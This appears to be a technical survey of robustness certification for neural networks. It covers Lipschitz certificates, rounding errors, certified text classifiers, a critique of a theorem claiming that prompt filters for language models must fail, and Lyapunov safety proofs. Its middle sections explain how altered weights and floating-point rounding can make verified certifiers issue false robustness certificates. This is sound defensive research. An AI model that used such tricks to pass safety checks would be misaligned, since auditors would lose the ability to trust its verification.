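Computers cannot find a spectral norm exactly, so certifiers approximate it. A common method, power iteration, repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector. The vector turns toward the direction of greatest stretch, and the measured stretch rises toward the spectral norm but never exceeds it. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the first measurement is 1.58 and the second is 1.96. A certifier that stopped at 1.58 would convert the margin of 1.2 into a radius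 of 0.54 instead of 0.42.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certifiers were unsound and could be exploited to certify inputs that were not robust. In one of their demonstrations, as Brau and colleagues recount, a certifier passed 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

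To fix this, Tobler and colleagues use a method called Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares its spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never smaller than its spectral norm. A certifier can therefore repeat the multiplication n times, each time using the previous result, then compute this upper bound and take its square root n times to undo the squaring. For the two-by-two identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound starts at 1.41, falls to 1.19 and then 1.09, and is within 0.0001 of 1 after 12 rounds. Stopping early is safe because it overestimates L.

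The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding. The network itself still rounds, but the proof assumes that it computes with real numbers.

### Rounding and the order of sums

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in the common 32-bit format. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example of the rounding error this can cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits and is rounded to 2²⁴. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1.

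The order of the terms also matters. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each internal value, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores for the same input on different machines.

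Murray argues that a network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. A program that adds 1 to its input shows the problem. In real arithmetic, its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit floating point, the smallest number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The program returns 1 for the input 2⁻²⁴, but returns 1 + 2⁻²³ for the next input the format can store, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ larger. The output changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input.

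Any function computed in a format with finitely many numbers has some Lipschitz constant, because no two different inputs are closer than the format's smallest gap. But replacing 1 with 17 million in the certificate would divide the radius by 17 million, which makes the constant useless.

### The first false certificates

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack a different kind of tool, a complete verifier. Such a tool either proves that an input is robust or finds a counterexample, so in principle it leaves no safety margin.

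Jia and Rinard's attack relies on continuity. A picture's worst-case margin is the smallest margin anywhere within the allowed distance of it. In real arithmetic, this changes continuously as the picture changes. It is positive for a robust picture and negative for a picture of another class, so somewhere between them it is positive but as small as we like. Jia and Rinard looked for such borderline pictures by dimming test images until the verifier could only just prove them robust. They then took the nearby picture with the smallest margin and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused the network to put it in another class.

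They tested 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, on five implementations of the same arithmetic. They found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from one fast method of computing convolutions, which rounds less precisely than the others.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove robustness even where it holds. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. This conservatism seemed to protect it, although Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false certificate when they chose the network's weights themselves.

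Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not reliably protect against rounding error, because nothing limits the error to that difference, and someone who controls the weights can enlarge it. They suggest quantization instead, which restricts a network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct result exactly.

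### Does a cautious certificate absorb the error?

Lipschitz certificates are also conservative, since L usually overstates how fast the scores can change. Murray tested whether this conservatism is enough, using Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier and the three networks they had evaluated it on. The networks classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing images, and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The first search started from a test image, crossed into another class and then moved back toward the boundary in ever smaller steps. It found false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. The certified radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. They varied with the number format, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and never exceeding 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic.

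A user of the certifier would care more about ordinary images at ordinary radii, which were 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three networks. At these radii, Murray searched around every certified test image for another 8-bit image that the network classified differently, and found none.

The running example shows why such cases are hard to find. With a margin of 1.2 and L = 2, the margin can shrink by at most 0.85 within a distance of 0.3, leaving at least 0.35. Rounding errors of a few millionths are too small to eliminate that remainder, which is even larger if L is overstated.

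In the third experiment, Murray changed the weights so that the networks add a very large constant to some internal values and cancel it later. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point, rounding loses detail. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0, while doing the same with 0.04 gives 0.0625.

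The altered MNIST network correctly classified 98.33% of test images, down from 98.40%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of them (0.25%) Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Murray also found counterexamples to 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the real numbers may be higher.

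The certifier uses only the margins and the Lipschitz constants. The alteration barely changed the margins and did not change the constants, so the certifier could not detect it.

### Adding a bound on rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately. Write K for the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is at most L√2, and ε for the radius. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in the margin at the input x itself, and let E₁ bound it at every input within ε of x. Then for any such input x′:

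floating-point margin at x′
≥ real margin at x′ − E₁
≥ real margin at x − Kε − E₁
≥ floating-point margin at x − E₀ − Kε − E₁

The first and last steps convert between floating-point and real arithmetic, and the middle step uses the Lipschitz constant where it is valid. If the last line is positive, the top class stays the same throughout the region.

In the running example, K is 2.83. Suppose the two rounding bounds add up to 0.11. At a radius of 0.3, the last line is 1.2 − 0.85 − 0.11 = 0.24, so the certificate is still valid. At a radius of 0.4, Kε is 1.13, which leaves only 0.07 for rounding. That is less than 0.11, so the input fails the new check, although it would have passed the old one.

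The certifier computes the rounding bounds one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, then adds new error that grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. If each layer can double the old error and add 0.001, the bound after three layers is 0.007. The certifier also checks at each layer that no value can exceed the largest number the format can store, because the error formulas fail if one does.

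The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It certified nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii. However, it also rejects some inputs that may well be robust. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each check certified in 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, in two versions.

| Test set | Radius | Real-number check | With rounding bound | With 64-bit measurements |
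|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The last column applies before deployment, when developers can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two runs shows the actual error at the input and size of the internal values, which the certifier can use in place of some of its worst-case estimates.

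The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certificates because its inputs are large relative to the radius. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the allowance Kε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph, treated as a vector, is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for an EMNIST picture. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points. The lost certificates may still be correct, since Murray found no counterexample to any of them and the rounding bound assumes the worst case at every layer.

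The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. Finding the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network this way takes about 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

The rounding bound eliminates no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but eliminates all of them in 16-bit arithmetic, where the audit's verdict on the repaired certificate is therefore "empty".

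Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program that handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory assumes standard rounding, which some hardware and software do not follow. For instance, Murray found that TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with 0. An extension of the theory covers this case, but Murray did not check the extension in Rocq.

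### A sound bound on the wrong computation

Many other verifiers use interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation and rounds both outward. The resulting bounds can contain the real-number result but exclude the value a deployed network computes. For example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gets exactly 1 as both bounds, which is the real sum. A machine that adds the same terms in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0.

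Szász and colleagues prove that if a deployment environment may add terms in any order, then for some input and some order of addition in the verifier, the verifier's interval leaves out a result the deployed system could produce. They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks designed to expose this failure, and none was sound in deployment.

Szász and colleagues did not test Lipschitz certifiers, but they did test DeepPoly, which Murray uses as a floating-point-sound baseline. The two papers are compatible if "sound" always means sound for a particular way of running the network. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is sound if it follows the same fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. They expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions of this kind.

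Murray's rounding bound needs a weaker assumption about order, because the formula for the error in a sum holds for every order of its terms, although the machine-checked proof covers only one order. The bound still depends on precision, so a certificate for 32-bit arithmetic does not apply if someone later converts the network to 16 bits to save memory.

### How much this matters for ordinary networks

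The evidence suggests that rounding hardly affects the older certificates for networks trained in the usual way. The largest radius in Murray's 32-bit search on unaltered networks was about 70,000 times smaller than the smallest standard radius, and no ordinary test image had a counterexample at the standard radii. On MNIST, adding the rounding bound removes only about one certificate in 400. Murray accepts that the real-number certifier is sound in this practical sense for the three networks.

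But the reply assumes that rounding errors are small, which the older certifier never checks. Developers who trained a network themselves and run it in 32-bit arithmetic have good reason to believe this, but someone who downloads the weights from a stranger does not, because a deliberately altered network can have nearly the same accuracy and margins as an unaltered one. The reply is also weaker at lower precision, even for unaltered networks. The largest radius in the 16-bit search was about a sixteenth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius, and many developers use 16-bit or smaller formats to make large networks cheaper to run.

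## Checking claims about models that read text

Margin certificates are hard to apply to language models for two reasons. A certificate covers every input within a stated distance, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens and can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A certificate also requires a network with a finite Lipschitz constant, and nearly all language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded.

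### Why attention needs bounded inputs

A transformer first replaces each token with a fixed vector of numbers, called its embedding. Attention then replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of that vector and the vectors at other positions. To find the weights for one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's vector with each vector in the average, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the answers so they add up to 1. Trained matrices also adjust the vectors, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

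Suppose three positions hold the numbers t, 100 and −100. When t = 0, the products of t with each number are all 0, so the weights are equal and the output at the first position is the average, 0. When t = 0.01, the products are about 0, 1 and −1, and the weights are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The output is then 57.5, a change 5,750 times as large as the change in t. If the other two numbers are s and −s, the output near t = 0 changes (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as t. This ratio is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

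Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the rate of change of standard dot-product self-attention has no upper bound. The rate depends on the variance of the numbers being averaged, which can be arbitrarily large.

The rate of change is a continuous function of the input, so it has a largest value on a compact set, by the extreme value theorem. If the set is also convex, the straight line between any two inputs stays inside it, so that largest value is a Lipschitz constant.

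Real models meet the condition that inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this assumption restricts little, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that normalization layers inside the network rescale each vector before attention receives it. The bound R on the vectors' length then depends only on the network's weights.

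The constant can still be large. For n vectors of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that it is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the weights. For very long sequences, they give another bound that does not depend on n but grows faster than exponentially with R. In two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2, they measured the constant near excerpts of real text and found that it grew only like the fourth root of n, so going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply it by about 3. They also constructed inputs to the attention layer for which it grew like √n, which would multiply it by 10, and a certificate has to allow for these inputs.

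Normalization divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so it magnifies differences a thousandfold when the spread is 0.001. Brau and colleagues note that this magnification grows without limit as the spread approaches 0. Software usually adds a small constant to the divisor, which caps the magnification at a high value. An auditor who accepts that the inputs to attention are bounded therefore also has to check the normalization layer that bounds them.

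### Transformers built to have a small constant

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant for each sequence length, even on unbounded inputs. More recently, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) redesigned the whole network in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step, removed normalization, and changed how layers combine. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, so a block with constant 1 can double the constant of the whole network, and twelve such blocks can raise it to 4,096. In a network of N layers, Newhouse and colleagues instead add (N − 1)/N of the input to 1/N of the block's output, which keeps the constant at 1 if the block's is 1.

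A small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on held-out Shakespeare text. A model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text with a bound of 10, predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

With that bound, even a margin of 100 gives a radius far too small to distinguish from 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The true constant is probably much lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. A certificate still needs a proven bound, which these measurements don't provide.

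Even a bound of 10 may certify nothing about text. With a margin of 2, the radius is about 0.14. If the nearest other token's embedding is 0.5 away, no other prompt lies within that radius, so the certificate covers only the original prompt. Inserting a word changes the input more than replacing one, because it shifts every later token to a new position. The audit would class such a certificate as valid for vectors but empty for prompts.

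*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query, the one token whose output is wanted, when the rest of the context stays fixed. Its constant with respect to the context is finite. The constant of 1 could support a certificate for a changed query, but in text any token can change. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, and they thought these designs were more useful for keeping training stable.

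### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance is a more natural measure for text. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A Lipschitz constant for this distance limits how much one edit can change the output.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that computes such a constant for convolutional text classifiers. The classifier turns each character into a vector and slides a window of q characters along the text. At each step, it multiplies the q vectors in the window by q matrices, one for each vector, adds the results, and replaces negative numbers with 0. It then sums over all windows, and a last layer turns the totals into class scores.

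Levenshtein distance doesn't apply to the vectors inside the network, so the method uses an extension called the ERP distance. It charges a replacement the distance between the two vectors and an insertion or deletion the length of the vector. Each layer then gets a bound:

- For the embeddings, M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
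- For a convolution, M(K) is the sum of the norms of the q matrices, because a character appears once in each position of the window.
- For the last layer, the bound is the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

The product G bounds how much one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, using the rival class that gives the smallest result. If G = 3 and the margin is 7, the certificate covers two edits. The formula has no factor of √2 because G bounds the change in the margin directly.

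Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or less. The table gives the percentage of texts that a model classifies correctly and the percentage that also pass each test. For each data set, it shows the version of the model with the best LipsLev result at one edit.

| Data set | Correct | Brute force, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
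|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

Brute force runs the model on every text one edit away, up to 85,686 for an AG-News item. For the AG-News model in the table, this took about 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds. The constraint reduces accuracy, however. On SST-2, unconstrained models classified 86% to 89% of validation texts correctly but had no certificates, while constrained models classified 63% to 67% correctly.

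### An insertion that breaks the bound

The convolution bound is correct for replacements. But an insertion also shifts every later character, so windows that span the insertion point combine different characters than before. The ERP distance does not capture this shift, because inserting a vector of zeros adds nothing to the distance even though it moves everything after it by one place.

A small counterexample shows that the theorem fails for insertions. Let the alphabet be a and b, with embeddings 1 and 0. One convolution with a window of nine characters can compute both the number of a's and the number of a's that have no a eight places later. Let the margin be 0.78 times the first total minus the second.

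The text "ab" repeated ten times contains ten a's, and only the last four have no a eight places later. The margin is 7.8 − 4 = 3.8. If we measure vectors by their largest entry, which the theorem allows, the three layer bounds are 1, 2 and 1.78, so G = 3.56. The radius 3.8/3.56 rounds down to 1, so the certificate covers any single edit. But inserting one b in the middle leaves four more a's with no a eight places later. That count rises to 8 and the margin falls to −0.2, so the classifier changes its answer even though the edit is within the certified radius.

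For models with one convolution layer, like all those in the table, the certificate can be repaired to cover insertions and deletions by multiplying G by (q + 1)/2. A text then needs 3 times the margin on SST-2, where q = 5, and 5.5 times the margin on the other data sets, where q = 10. The brute-force figures do not rely on the bound and are at least as high as LipsLev's in every row, so the totals give no sign that the flaw affects the trained models at one edit. The figures for two edits have no such check.

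A correct radius would still say nothing about meaning. One edit turns "now approved" into "not approved", a change that a classifier should notice.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list obstacles to applying their method to modern language models. A tokenizer groups characters before the model receives them, so one typing error can change several tokens, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for that step. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and the known fixes use distances between vectors rather than edit distances between texts.

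### Measuring sensitivity from data

One can measure how much a model's output varies at each scale instead of proving a single Lipschitz constant. The modulus of continuity ω(t) is the largest difference in output between any two inputs at most t apart. It can be more informative than a Lipschitz constant. For example, the square root on [0, 1] has no Lipschitz constant, but its modulus of continuity is √t.

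Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, compute a discrete version from a finite sample by comparing every pair of points. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights. For a one-layer network with a true Lipschitz constant of 1.12, it gave 1.11.

The estimate can fall below the true value but never exceed it, because the sample may miss the worst pair. It can therefore serve as a diagnostic but not as a certificate, just as power iteration can underestimate a spectral norm. The convergence proof assumes that the inputs form a compact, convex set and that the sample fills it ever more densely. Prompts do not form a convex set, and Dölz and colleagues tested the method on tables and images, not on text. The definition needs only distances, so someone could use it on pairs of prompts with edit distance, but the convergence proof would not apply.

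### A theorem against input filters

So far the hypotheses have supported guarantees of safety. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, use continuity to argue for the opposite, that a certain kind of protection must fail. They consider a filter D that rewrites each prompt before a language model receives it. A score f measures how far the model's response to a prompt departs from acceptable behavior, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Their theorem says that if the space of prompts is connected, f is continuous, and both safe prompts and prompts scoring above τ exist, no filter can do all of the following:

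- be continuous
- leave every safe prompt unchanged
- make every output safe, so that f(D(x)) < τ for every x

The proof is short:

1. The set of points that D leaves unchanged is closed. If a sequence of unchanged points converges to x, continuity gives D(x) = x.
2. Every safe prompt is unchanged, so every limit of safe prompts is unchanged too.
3. The safe region is open, because f is continuous. If it were also closed, it and its complement would split the space into two open parts, which connectedness rules out.
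4. Some sequence of safe prompts therefore converges to a point z that is not safe. Its score is at least τ because it is not safe, and at most τ because it is a limit of safe points. So f(z) = τ and D(z) = z, and the filter has failed at z.

The argument needs neither compactness nor convexity. Bhatt and colleagues show that the other hypotheses are all necessary by giving a counterexample for each. They also show that if the filter rewords safe prompts but changes their scores by at most ε, some point at the threshold still ends up with a score of at least τ − ε.

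The failure may be very slight, however. Let prompts be the points of [0, 1], with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter that replaces every x above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, and no output scores above 0.5. If outputs that score 0.5 do harm, the designer can set the threshold at 0.49 instead, though the filter will then alter a few harmless prompts. Bhatt and colleagues agree that the theorem is harmless if behavior at the threshold is benign.

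In two dimensions, a continuous filter can fail much more badly if the safe region surrounds the unsafe one. Suppose the prompts fill a disk and the unsafe ones fill a smaller disk in the middle. By a result equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a disk to itself that leaves the rim unchanged must reach every point. A continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged therefore sends some prompt to the worst one, and lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this.

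Bhatt and colleagues instead use Lipschitz constants to find a region of failures. Let K be the filter's constant, and let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewritten version. The filter moves a prompt at distance d from z by at most (K + 1)d, so the score falls by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the original score exceeded τ by more than that, the rewritten prompt is still unsafe. But ℓ depends on the filter, and if a filter lowers the score as steeply as the score can change anywhere, no prompt satisfies this condition. The result therefore applies only to filters that move prompts in directions where the score changes slowly.

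### From the continuum back to prompts

Token sequences form a discrete space, which is not connected. On such a space, a filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe. This filter may be very hard to build because it has to recognize unsafe prompts, a difficulty the theorem does not address.

*Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*, a page on the project's website, answers this objection. It places finitely many tested prompts in a connected space and uses the Tietze extension theorem to extend any scores on those prompts to a continuous function on the whole space. If at least one tested prompt is safe and at least one is unsafe, the impossibility holds for every such extension. The page concludes that "the impossibility is a property of the data" and not of the extension chosen.

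The bridge extends the score, but the theorem also involves the filter. Lean has checked the bridge, and the formal statement assumes that the filter is continuous on the whole space and leaves every point with a score below τ unchanged. Most of those points are not prompts, so nothing requires a real filter to leave them unchanged.

Suppose there are two prompts, at 0 and 1 on a line, with scores 0 and 1 and τ = 0.5. The real filter sends both to 0, so it succeeds on every prompt. We can extend the score as f(x) = x, and extend the filter by leaving x unchanged up to 0.5 and sending it to 1 − x after that. The extended filter is continuous and leaves every safe point unchanged. The theorem requires it to fail somewhere, and it fails only at 0.5. There is no prompt at 0.5 and no model produced that score, so the theorem holds for the extension but does not imply a failure on either prompt.

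Part of the argument still holds for discrete prompts if we replace continuity with a numerical bound. Suppose eleven prompts, numbered 0 to 10, lie in a row, each one edit from the next, and only 4, 5 and 6 are unsafe. If a filter leaves 3 and 7 unchanged and never returns an unsafe prompt, it must send some pair of neighbors to prompts on opposite sides of the gap, which are at least four edits apart. A complete filter on this row therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 4, and with a wider gap the minimum would be larger. This matters to a designer who wants similar prompts to get similar rewrites, but it doesn't make any output unsafe.

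### What a finite filter gives up

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a result for finite sets without using topology. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must send two different prompts to the same one. The filter sends any unsafe prompt u to a safe prompt D(u). It leaves D(u) unchanged, so it sends two different prompts, u and D(u), to D(u).

A filter that turns every unsafe prompt into "Hello" is designed to remove the differences between them. Bhatt and colleagues describe this loss of information as the mechanism by which the filter works. The model behind the filter receives the same input whether the user typed "Hello" or an unsafe prompt, so any system that logs or investigates suspicious prompts has to read them before the filter replaces them.

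### What the experiment tested

Bhatt and colleagues sorted prompts into a 25-by-25 grid by two features of their wording and used a language model to judge the responses. The main run, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, filled 82 of the 625 cells, and 66 of these scored above the threshold of 0.5. For each filter, the team compared the cells that the Lipschitz result predicted would stay unsafe with the cells that did.

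The first filter was the identity, which changes nothing. Predictions matched outcomes exactly in all three runs, including 66 out of 66 cells in the main one. This match was guaranteed because ℓ = 0 for the identity, so the predicted set is the cells that score above τ, and the outcome is the same set by definition.

The next filters could move a cell by a limited number of grid steps. They are not continuous, so the theorem does not rule out their success. With limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps, they left 55, 47, 29, 3 and 0 unsafe cells, respectively. On this grid, giving up continuity was enough to make a filter complete. But the filters only moved cells in a calculation, and nobody rewrote a prompt, so their success is no better evidence about a working filter than failure would have been.

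The last test used a smooth filter on a smooth surface fitted to the scores. The result predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as the first confirmation that was neither automatic nor empty, but the test is weak evidence about filters. They built the filter to move cells at 89.5° to the direction in which the score falls fastest, so less than 1% of each step was in that direction, and 68 cells were unsafe afterward. The filter moved all 82 cells, including 16 whose measured scores were not above the threshold, although the theorem assumes that the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged. The theorem also requires a point z with a score of exactly τ, but the closest cell's score differed from τ by 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1.

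If a filter meets the hypotheses, the conclusion follows by proof, so more data of this kind would settle little. An experiment could usefully test whether filters in actual use meet the hypotheses, but this one did not examine any such filters.

### Which filters the theorem covers

Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover safety training, changes to model architecture, output filters, combinations of several defenses or human review. It also does not cover blocklists, discrete classifiers or systems that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. They warn against reading the result as proof that defense is futile, and recommend choosing a threshold at which behavior is still benign and monitoring prompts that come close to it.

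Those exclusions remove much of the scope claimed in the paper's introduction. The introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defenses with the structure the theorem rules out. But such a classifier makes a discrete decision to flag or pass each prompt, so it falls under the exclusions.

The theorem applies most plausibly to a filter that works on embeddings. A network that maps vectors to vectors, without turning them back into tokens, is usually continuous, and the space of vectors is connected. If the designers also want every safe vector left unchanged, because other software may supply vectors that correspond to no text, all the theorem's hypotheses hold. If they care only about real prompts, the requirement covers finitely many isolated points. The Tietze theorem then extends a perfect filter on those points to a continuous map on the whole space, so continuity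 doesn't rule out a perfect filter for real prompts.

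## Checking a safety proof for a system that acts over time

The certificates so far cover one output for one input. A controller, which is the program or network that steers a machine, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state from which it acts next. Because it is impossible to check every path the machine could take, control theorists assign a number to each state and prove an inequality about a single step. If the inequality holds at every state, we can apply it repeatedly, so it covers paths of any length.

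### A number for every state

Write g(x) for the state that follows x while the controller is running, and let x* be the state where the designers want the machine to settle, such as a pole standing upright. A Lyapunov function V acts like a height above x*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, require that V(x*) = 0, that V is positive at every other state, and that for some κ > 0

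V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

With κ = 0.2, V shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, so it tends to 0. In continuous time, the state moves with velocity f(x), and the condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x). The left side is the rate at which V changes along the path.

The remaining step, showing that the state tends to x* when V tends to 0, uses compactness. If the region is compact and V is continuous, then by the extreme value theorem V has a smallest value m outside any small ball around x*, and m is positive. Once V falls below m, the state must be inside the ball.

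A barrier function h keeps a machine away from danger without bringing it to any particular state. It is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies, for some α > 0,

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x)

After time t, h is therefore at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so a path that starts where h is positive never reaches an unsafe state.

For a machine that moves partly at random, the corresponding tool is a supermartingale, a function V ≥ 0 whose expected value never rises:

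E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x)

If V is at least 1 at every unsafe state and 0.01 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. If it were higher, the average of V over all paths, each stopped at its first unsafe state, would exceed the starting value of 0.01. A proof that the machine also reaches a target requires V to fall by at least some fixed amount on average at every state outside the target.

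Engineers used to derive these functions by hand. Researchers now often train neural networks to serve as V or h, but training tests the inequality only at sampled states.

### From finitely many checks to every state

Let D(x) be the margin by which the inequality holds at x, for example (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x)). Suppose D has Lipschitz constant 10 and a computer finds that D is at least 0.1 at some point. D can fall by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 within a distance of 0.01, so the inequality holds at every state within that distance. In one dimension, each such point covers an interval of length 0.02, so 100 of them can cover [−1, 1].

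In more dimensions, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each point covers a small cube. A grid then needs 100 points per dimension, or 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At a million checks per second, the two-dimensional grid takes a hundredth of a second and the six-dimensional grid takes eleven and a half days. If the constant of 10 applies to Euclidean distance instead, the six-dimensional grid needs about 216 times as many points, because the corners of each cube are farther from its center than its faces are.

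Compactness guarantees that some finite grid is fine enough, because a continuous D that is positive everywhere on a compact region has a positive minimum, which serves as the margin. But D is 0 at x*, so it cannot exceed 0.1 within 0.01 of x*. Removing only x* doesn't help, because the remaining region is not closed and D has no positive minimum on it.

Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighborhood of x*. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) leave out states within 10⁻⁶ of x*, a region they report is 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the one other verifiers leave out. This omission weakens the conclusion because, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points out, such a check can show at best that the machine comes close to x* and stays close, but not that it converges.

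An even grid checks more points than necessary where D is large. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) start with one box and compute a lower bound on D by taking its value at the midpoint and subtracting the Lipschitz constant times the distance to a corner. If the bound is negative, they split the box in half and repeat. They also bound the second and third derivatives, which lets them use the actual slope at each midpoint instead of the steepest possible slope. Their algorithm reports success once it has found the minimum of D to within a tolerance δ, even if D might be as low as −δ, so the designers need to build in a margin larger than δ.

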